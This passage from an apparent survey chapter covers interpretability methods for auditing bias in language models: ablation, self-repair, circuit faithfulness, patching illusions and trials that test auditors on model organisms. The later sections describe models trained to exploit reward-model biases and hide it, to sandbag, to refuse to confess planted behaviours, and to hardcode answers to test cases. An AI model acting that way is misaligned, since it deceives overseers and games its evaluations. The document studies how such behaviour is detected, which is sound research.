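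The formula also helps explain why ablation methods disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for one applicant and 2 for an otherwise identical applicant with a different name. Replacing the 4 with 2 gives *λ* = −1, and replacing it with the midpoint, 3, gives *λ* = 0. Setting it to zero gives *λ* = −3, which is far outside the range between the two applicants. Using the neuron's average over a large set of résumés could give any value of *λ*. These interventions remove different amounts of the signal, so other components compensate by different amounts.

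### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair can also depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same name-completion task in six Pythia models. They ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Other components made up for the entire loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but about 0.38 logits remained lost in the model with 12 billion.

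To find the source of the repair, they divided the result into parts:

*loss at the output = contribution removed − weaker suppression − backup response − change in normalisation*

The suppression comes from heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads stop promoting "Mary", these heads suppress it less. They normally lowered the score by 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so reducing the suppression offset less of the loss in the largest model. The backup response, which is the change in all other components, also offset less of the loss in larger models. Normalisation is the rescaling step before the model computes its logits.

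An auditor can't assume that other tasks follow the same pattern, or that a large model has no backup components. A result from a small model may also be a poor guide to how much a larger one will compensate. The auditor should therefore ablate suspected components together as well as separately. Repeating an ablation with all other components held at their original outputs shows how much of the effect self-repair was hiding.

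### Comparing with random circuits and other tasks

Even a good score needs a baseline, because if a circuit contains half of the model, a random half might also preserve much of the behaviour. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* that their circuits were 80% more faithful than random circuits containing up to 60% of the model.

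The random set should match the circuit in both the number and type of components, since removing an MLP layer usually does more damage than removing one attention head. Li and Subramani (2026) matched both in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They also asked whether a circuit is *consistent*, meaning that the same components matter across examples of a task, and whether it is *specific* to that task.

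Researchers tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. Consistency was the average share of an example's selected components that also belonged to this circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples, then subtracted the average drop that ablating the other tasks' circuits caused on the same examples.

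The researchers repeated this with single neurons instead of whole components, and with two ways of calculating the attribution scores:

| Parts of the circuit | Attribution method | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
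| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task, since ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the right one. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but most of the important neurons changed from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features gave results similar to those for neuron circuits.

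Specificity was low mainly because the circuits overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Components like these may be necessary for nearly everything the model does. Ablating them would reduce the model's other abilities along with a hiring bias.

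The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. When circuits were made up of whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either. Circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks shared 56%.

Auditors can also use faithfulness to check whether a bias circuit is specific to the bias, by running a circuit from an unrelated task on the bias prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that their circuit for naming the category a thing belongs to was moderately faithful on the gender-bias task, probably because it was much larger than their other circuits. If a circuit for an unrelated task reproduces a bias almost as well as the proposed bias circuit, the auditor has little reason to call the proposed circuit a mechanism for bias.

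### Fresh inputs and new wordings

An auditor who finds and tests a circuit on the same prompts may select components that matter only for those prompts. Mueller and colleagues guard against this with a private test set. For the name-completion task, this set contains people and objects that do not appear in the public data. An auditor of a hiring model could similarly set aside some names, résumés and job descriptions before searching for the circuit.

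A circuit can depend on the wording of the prompt, so testing it with new names in the same sentence is not enough. A stronger test would move the applicant's name from the heading to a cover letter, rewrite the instructions and replace a bulleted list with paragraphs. The auditor should report the score for each version, since an average could hide a version on which the circuit fails.

### How these failures look in a bias audit

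Suppose a model selects white applicants for interviews 8 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black applicants, and an auditor has found a circuit that appears to be responsible. Ablating the circuit closes the gap on the résumé template used to find it. On a different template, the gap is still 7 points, because the applicant's name affects the decision through another path in the model. The auditor has found a circuit for one template but has not removed the model's bias.

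A backup can mislead the auditor earlier in the search. For example, if ablating either of two heads alone reduces the gap only from 8 points to 7.5, the auditor might leave both out of the circuit, even though ablating them together would reduce the gap to 2 points.

The gap in interview rates between the groups can also close for the wrong reason. If the model selects 60% of applicants for interview before the ablation and 99% afterwards, almost no room is left for a gap. The auditor can detect this by checking the overall interview rate and whether the model still distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones.

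If the circuit alone produces a gap of 20 points, it probably leaves out components that reduce the bias in the full model. Reporting the 20 points would exaggerate the bias that applicants face. Overlooking those components is also risky, because someone who later compresses the model or removes "unnecessary" heads might remove them and increase the bias.

An average faithfulness of 0.9 could come from 1.6 on engineering jobs and 0.2 on nursing jobs, in which case the circuit exaggerates the bias in one occupation and accounts for little of it in the other. If setting the circuit's activations to zero makes the model favour Black applicants by 5 points, this may only mean that zero is far outside their normal range. The auditor should repeat the test with the activations set to the midpoint between the two groups before concluding that the model has an opposite underlying bias.

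## Why a circuit that passes the tests may not be the only explanation

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still be only one of several that fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model takes an input of 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals the input.

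If an auditor ablates B by setting it to 0, A alone still gives the right output for both inputs. If the auditor ablates A instead, B does the same. Each node by itself is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit, and so is the pair. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the only complete description of the model. It also leaves a tie between A and B, which no general preference for simpler explanations can break because the two nodes are interchangeable.

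The auditor can settle the question by giving the model an input of 0 and setting one node to 1. The table compares the model's output with what each circuit predicts:

| | Input 1 | Input 0 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

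Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every column. A completeness test would also expose the problem, because ablating A in the full model changes nothing. In a large model, however, that test would show that another route exists but not where it is.

Each additional intervention can rule out explanations that previously fit perfectly, and never adds new ones. The right interventions are obvious in this example, but in a large model, redundant routes may be active only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would distinguish them. An auditor who can't tell two circuits apart should report both.

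### Two routes for gender

Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant if either of two attention heads carries the information that she is a woman. Removing one head leaves the bias in place, because the other is enough to cause the rejection. Patching one head at a time reveals them only when the patch goes from the woman's application into the man's. Patching one head at a time also worked in only one direction for the two heads that passed on an applicant's name.

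*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of connection in circuits. In an OR gate, any one input is enough; in an AND gate, all inputs are necessary; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share. Overwriting activations in the original run finds every input to AND gates but misses some inputs to OR gates. Restoring original activations in the altered run finds every input to OR gates but misses some inputs to AND gates. Both methods find every input to ADDER gates.

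Most automatic methods use only the first kind of intervention. A method that removes connections one by one usually keeps only one input to an OR gate, because the last input becomes essential once the others are gone. Attribution patching can miss all the inputs, since a small change to one has no effect while another is active.

Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions and compare the results. Connections that appear only in the first search belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the second belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will be misclassified. The researchers found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function.

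In a bias audit, the same two heads can look like an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on the direction of the patch. If one head carrying "woman" is enough for a rejection, both heads must carry "man" for an acceptance. The auditor should therefore record the direction of each patch along with its result.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which they had trained to compute XOR. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

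On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

A simplified example shows how one neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron in a hiring model has these activations:

| Applicant | Activation |
|---|---|
| Man, no career break | 0.1 |
| Woman, no career break | 0.4 |
| Man, career break | 0.4 |
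| Woman, career break | 0.9 |

If the auditor counts the neuron as "on" above 0.2, the neuron detects applicants who are women or have had a career break. At a threshold of 0.6, it detects only women who have had a career break. Both labels fit the data, but each limits how the auditor can label neurons in later layers. The choice of label also affects which applicants appear to be at risk of discrimination.

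Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy, which starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A match counted only if changing an intermediate step of the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. They tested two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

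The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

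These counts are probably higher than the number of serious alternative explanations an auditor would face. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, and the researchers did not require circuits to be complete. But the 159 matches had passed a test based on interventions, so stricter testing still left more than one explanation.

We don't know whether language models have as many explanations, because nobody can list all their circuits. The closest evidence comes from a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced what those layers compute.

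### Patches that open an unused route

The explanations so far each describe a route that the model uses, but a patch can also change the output through a route that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen when researchers patch only part of an activation, such as its position along one direction. Nguyen and Tan patched only part of an activation when they swapped 500 dimensions between applicants.

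In the simplest case, an activation has two numbers. The first depends on the applicant's gender, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the decision, but it is 0 for every applicant. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) for a woman and (0, 0) for a man. Gender has no effect on the decision here, and replacing the man's whole activation with the woman's doesn't change the decision.

Now suppose the auditor patches only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The formula is

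*patched activation = man's activation + (v · woman's activation − v · man's activation) v*

The woman's position along the diagonal is √2 and the man's is 0, so the patched activation is √2 · (1, 1)/√2, or (1, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the decision. The first number differs between the applicants and the second affects the decision, but the model itself never connects them. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude from this patch that the diagonal carries gender to the decision.

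Researchers who train a direction to have the largest possible effect may find a diagonal like this one. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They looked for a direction that represents which name came first, and patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A 100% drop in the logit difference means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average:

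| Patched part | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation of one MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet one direction within it seemed to account for almost half of the model's preference. Removing the part of this direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of its effect. Removing the corresponding part of a direction in the residual stream made little difference, so the model is much more likely to use the residual stream direction.

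MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 small, each one combines 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later layers. Misleading directions appeared even after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones.

The same problem affects edits to a model's weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that editing a fact in an MLP layer can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the layer stored the fact. By the same reasoning, an edit that removes a stereotype doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the stereotype.

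### The defence of subspace patching

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the method for learning directions, which several of them had helped develop. They argued that Makelov et al.'s results are facts about the geometry of activations rather than illusions. Real inputs also vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a useful direction can include a component that has no effect on those layers.

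Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three neurons with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third neuron carries the input. Yet when they removed the part of this neuron's direction that the output ignores, patching along the rest from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They concluded that the test for illusions rejects even a genuine direction.

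This calculation is flawed because Wu and colleagues patched with a direction that was too short. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction to about 0.45 of its original length, but the test requires a length of 1. With the length restored, the patch gives 5, and the third neuron passes.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. They regard a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since the same method reached about 85% in their own work on another task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of almost half the logit difference still matters, because several such components together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on facts that trained each direction on a single pair, such as the locations of two landmarks, because a direction should work on examples that the researchers did not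 use to find it.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean the MLP layer contains two active routes that cancel each other out. The hiring example shows why this is hard to rule out. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1) raises the second number by 1, and patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1), lowers it by 1, so an auditor could describe the two diagonals as opposing gender routes. The researchers consider this less likely in GPT-2, partly because such a pair would have to exist in almost every MLP layer between two parts of a circuit.

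As a practical check, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. If the changes are small enough, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the total only if the rest has the opposite effect.

In six small models, patching only a direction trained to produce the other answer had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested, each a combination of layer and sentence position. In one film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at one verb produced 9% of the total effect, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. At 4,300 places, the direction had an effect although whole-activation patches had no significant positive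 effect, even when combined with patches to another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total.

The excess came largely from the training goal. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, the directions' effects stayed close to it. Directions computed by subtracting one group's average activation from another's also had effects close to that of the whole activation on tasks where the group determines the answer.

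This gives auditors another reason to prefer directions based on averages, like those Karvonen and Marks used on résumés, over a subspace trained on the model's decisions. An auditor who does train a subspace should report both the effect of patching it and the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the subspace has a much larger effect, the auditor has found a way to control the model but has not shown that the model normally uses that subspace.

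### Roles that did not transfer to another prompt

Researchers often say that an attention head performs a particular role after it passes three tests: ablating the head damages the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) also tests whether the activation carries its supposed content into a different prompt.

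Quirke studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five heads reduced the probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by a factor of about 6.5 on average, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of question. Restoring one head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, so that head seemed a good candidate for signalling whether to add or subtract.

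Quirke then copied this head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by a factor of about 3.4, but the factor was about 3.8 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The patch had evidently carried over general information from the first prompt rather than the instruction to add.

Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the first three tests, and none passed the fourth. Some patches did almost nothing, some had an effect in the wrong direction, and others had no more effect than the controls.

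The failures don't prove that the models lack a transferable instruction. The experiment covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with only 25 questions for each task. Each patch also had to override a prompt that asked for a different operation. In a separate check, a direction known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The instruction may also be spread over many heads, or stored in MLP layers that Quirke did not test.

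An auditor who says that a head "carries gender" can run a similar test. Suppose the auditor found the head using nursing applications. The auditor can insert the head's activation from a woman's nursing application into a man's engineering application, then repeat the patch with a man's nursing application as the source. If both patches change the decision equally, the head probably carries information about the job or the document. If only the woman's activation has the expected effect, the evidence that the head carries gender is much stronger.

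### When an intervention that works is enough

Several explanations of one model need not be a problem. One auditor may say that a model penalises career breaks, and another may list the heads and neurons that apply the penalty. Both can be true because they describe the model at different levels. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying quantities but identical predictions. The explanations they counted in their own work are harder to reconcile in this way, because they deliberately compared conflicting explanations of the algorithm or its location at the same level.

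An auditor may also not need the one true explanation. An employer who wants to stop discrimination needs an intervention that closes the gap between groups without making the model worse at judging applicants. Karvonen and Marks achieved most of this in their hiring tests without identifying a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours judging explanations by how well they support prediction and control, as long as researchers state what they tested and how uncertain the result is.

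This argument holds for the inputs on which the intervention works, but it can fail on new inputs that activate a second route. Suppose node A in a hiring model responds to women's first names, and node B responds to memberships such as a women's chess club. Either one leads to a rejection. The auditor's test résumés differ only in the name, and none mentions a club.

On these résumés, a circuit containing only A is faithful, complete and minimal, and ablating A closes the gap. Patching activations between the résumés can't reveal B, because B has the same value in all of them. When the employer later receives applications that list clubs, the model rejects women again, even though the auditor's intervention worked on every test.

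The auditor could have found B by setting it to a value that never occurred in the test résumés. The later applications used the route through B even though the test résumés did not, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the result because the route was unused in testing. When a patch changes the output through an inactive route, the auditor therefore has reason to search for realistic inputs that activate it. If a thorough search finds none, the route is less likely to matter in practice.

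An auditor who only wants an intervention that works does not need to find a unique circuit, but still has to test the intervention on cues that were not used to design it. Karvonen and Marks tested theirs on college alumni networks. Because they edited every layer and position, they could also block routes they had not identified. Ablating a single head offers much less protection, so an auditor who relies on it needs more evidence that no other route exists.

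## Testing auditors on models with planted biases

When an auditor finds no second route from gender to a hiring decision, there may be none, or the auditor may have searched badly. To tell which, researchers test auditors on models with a planted bias, which the researchers put there through training. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. One method was tested this way, using actor names planted in film reviews. Larger trials compare many methods, or test whether a person or an AI agent can find a bias without being told what it is.

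### Hits and false alarms

Suppose researchers prepare 40 models, plant a bias in 20 and leave the other 20 clean. An auditor who doesn't know which is which reports a bias in 15 of the biased models and 4 of the clean ones.

*hit rate = biased models reported as biased / all biased models = 15/20 = 75%*

*false alarm rate = clean models reported as biased / all clean models = 4/20 = 20%*

The hit rate means little by itself, since an auditor who reports a bias in every model scores 100%. The chance that a flagged model is biased also depends on how common the bias is. If 20 of 200 models in use are biased, an auditor with a 75% hit rate and a 20% false positive rate would flag 15 of the biased models and 36 of the 180 clean ones, so only 29% of the flagged models would be biased.

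To measure false alarms, researchers need clean models that look suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included three in a trial on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Each had odd habits but had not been trained to underperform. One of them still solved only 52% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 63% for the original model, so the researchers did not require auditors to make a prediction about that model on those tasks. Further training can damage a model in ways nobody intended, so researchers have to check supposedly clean models for unintended underperformance.

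### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models systematically give high scores to some features that don't make an answer better. The researchers trained a language model to exploit these biases as shortcuts to a high score and to hide that it was doing so.

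Four teams with different access to the model investigated it without knowing its objective, and three of them worked out what the objective was. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) credits this partly to the teams' inspection of sparse autoencoder features. But the teams also used other techniques, such as questioning the model and reading its training data, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed. With only four teams, the result is also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

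People can't repeat the test once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent chat access, tools for analysing the training data and interpretability tools. It found the same hidden objective in only 13% of its attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a replica of the model for others to test.

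### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether the tool works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others are narrower, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two kinds of training to teach the models not to confess.

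The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Five of the tools used the model's internals:

- **Sparse autoencoder features** that were active on general questions.
- **The logit lens**, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into scores for the next word.
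- **An activation oracle**, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Two kinds of steering**, which add a direction to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess.

The agent did best with tools that didn't use the audited model's internals. Its success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. These tools had a second language model write varied prompts, for example to make the audited model continue a piece of raw text or write the user's side of a conversation.

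The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Overall, steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

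Internal tools helped a great deal with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with the activation oracle, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools. No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the model write users' messages, because the invented users mentioned working at Anthropic.

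An agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool supplies it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent, and a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same features.

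These figures are all hit rates. Every model had a planted behaviour and auditors could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would flag a clean model. Some of the misses may also have occurred because the model didn't reliably show its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than Qwen.

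### Looking for what other models lack

A planted objective should be easier to find if an auditor can first set aside everything the model has in common with other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared set of sparse features on four models, then described a fifth model in terms of them:

*h = Dz + r*

Here *h* is the fifth model's activation on some text, *z* lists how active the shared features are on the same text, and *D* is a linear map fitted to predict *h* from *z*. The residual *r* is the part of *h* that the shared features can't reproduce. Wu and Che trained a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the residual alone.

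Wu and Che planted three objectives, one at a time, in both Mistral and Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more active they were when the model pursued its objective than in control conversations. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six test runs. In Mistral, the best such feature had an average rank of 12 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9 with a method that compares two models. They did not run these two alternatives on Qwen.

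This experiment tested whether the method could locate an objective when the researchers already had prompts that triggered it. An auditor with those prompts could probably have spotted the dessert by reading the answers. The comparison with other methods was also uneven. Wu and Che trained the residual autoencoder on a few hundred conversations, many of them about the planted objective, whereas each alternative used 400 million tokens. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same conversations would show how much of the advantage came from removing the shared features.

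Pushing the activations against the six strongest residual features lowered the rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. The rate on control prompts was 0% before and after, so it couldn't have revealed any damage. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and a generic answer is unlikely to mention Lunaria Mousse.

A more serious limit for audits of race and gender is that the atlas treats any bias shared by all the reference models as normal and leaves it out of the residual. Many models learn from ordinary text to associate nurses with women, so an audit could easily miss that association.

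### Traces left by narrow training

The main objection to these trials is that planting a bias may make it unusually easy to find. Researchers typically plant a bias by training a finished model on a small dataset about a single subject, whereas a natural bias comes from patterns scattered across a huge and varied dataset.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after narrow finetuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the finetuning and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average change revealed the subject of the finetuning. When they added it to the activations of a model finetuned on false facts about cakes, the model answered an unrelated request with a method for baking a cake.

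An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models tested, after at most five exchanges with each. Without the information, the best agent identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by treating text about cakes as more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the activations along the direction of the change with those of the original model. All three models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

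A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore be detecting only the narrow training. This is less of a problem for AuditBench than for some trials, because half of the conversations used to plant its behaviours were ordinary. But Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may still be easier to audit than models that acquired their faults naturally.

### More realistic planted biases

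Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well.

Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy when Szablewski and colleagues tried it on a wider range of models. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, in small models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often, because a stronger habit is easier to detect whatever the method. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder for an activation oracle to detect in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

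Two other designs more often made the habit harder to detect. One worked the habit into the data that the model's developers had originally used for a late stage of training. The other trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model that already had the habit. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit 16.3% of the time in models trained on another model's outputs, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on several versions of the same planted behaviour.

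Careless planting can also make a bias harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a test model should keep the original's knowledge, conversational ability and style of reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to use demographic shortcuts on medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively and giving Asian patients low doses. The training included versions of the questions without the cue, so that the model would give the biased answer only when the cue was present. To limit the damage, they moved the weights part of the way back to the original:

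*weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · biased weights*

In one model with the age shortcut, setting *q* to 0.8 moved medical accuracy and reasoning style back towards the original model's without changing how often the bias appeared.

An AI agent then audited 163 of these models. It saw ten biased answers from each model, questioned the model and described the bias it suspected. It did best on the race shortcut and worst on the age shortcut. Sparse autoencoder features, steering the model towards honesty and a relative of the logit lens all helped the agent find the race shortcut, but steering made it worse at finding the age shortcut. The agent also did better when the model mentioned the patient's group in its written reasoning. For the race shortcut, activations contained more information about the bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while for the gender shortcut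 they contained less in models that had kept more conversational ability. An unrealistic test model can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

The alternative is to test tools on faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search models' responses for odd behaviour and edit the prompts to find its causes. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the model had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

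No one knows the full cause of such a behaviour, but researchers can measure the effect of each edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues therefore asked a second AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of the three tools improved predictions for either model tested, and this held for agents from three developers. The tools usually revealed both the cue and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

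This result supports the narrow-training objection but doesn't prove it, because the task changed along with the models. The agents had to predict the effect of an edit rather than discover a hidden behaviour. The result also isn't evidence against circuit audits, because the researchers excluded patching and steering. An agent that could intervene on the model could have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

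### Testing tools that trace the decision

Most of these trials test tools that read or steer activations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also tested a circuit tracer, which links features into a graph of how the model reached its answer. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned a false explanation, and the rest learned none.

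An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows its accuracy, with margins of error of about two points:

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
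| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, RelP, which traces the output back through the layers, helped most. Its advantage was larger when Zhong and colleagues scored only whether the auditor had named the right pieces of information. On that measure, for models without explanations, the auditor scored 78.4 out of 100 with RelP, 61.6 with no tool and 60.2 with the circuit tracer.

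RelP's scores depended mainly on whether a piece of information affected the decision. The logit lens responded mostly to which piece of information it was, such as the car's colour, whether or not the rule used it. This matters to an auditor looking for a shortcut, because a model can represent an applicant's gender without using it to make a decision.

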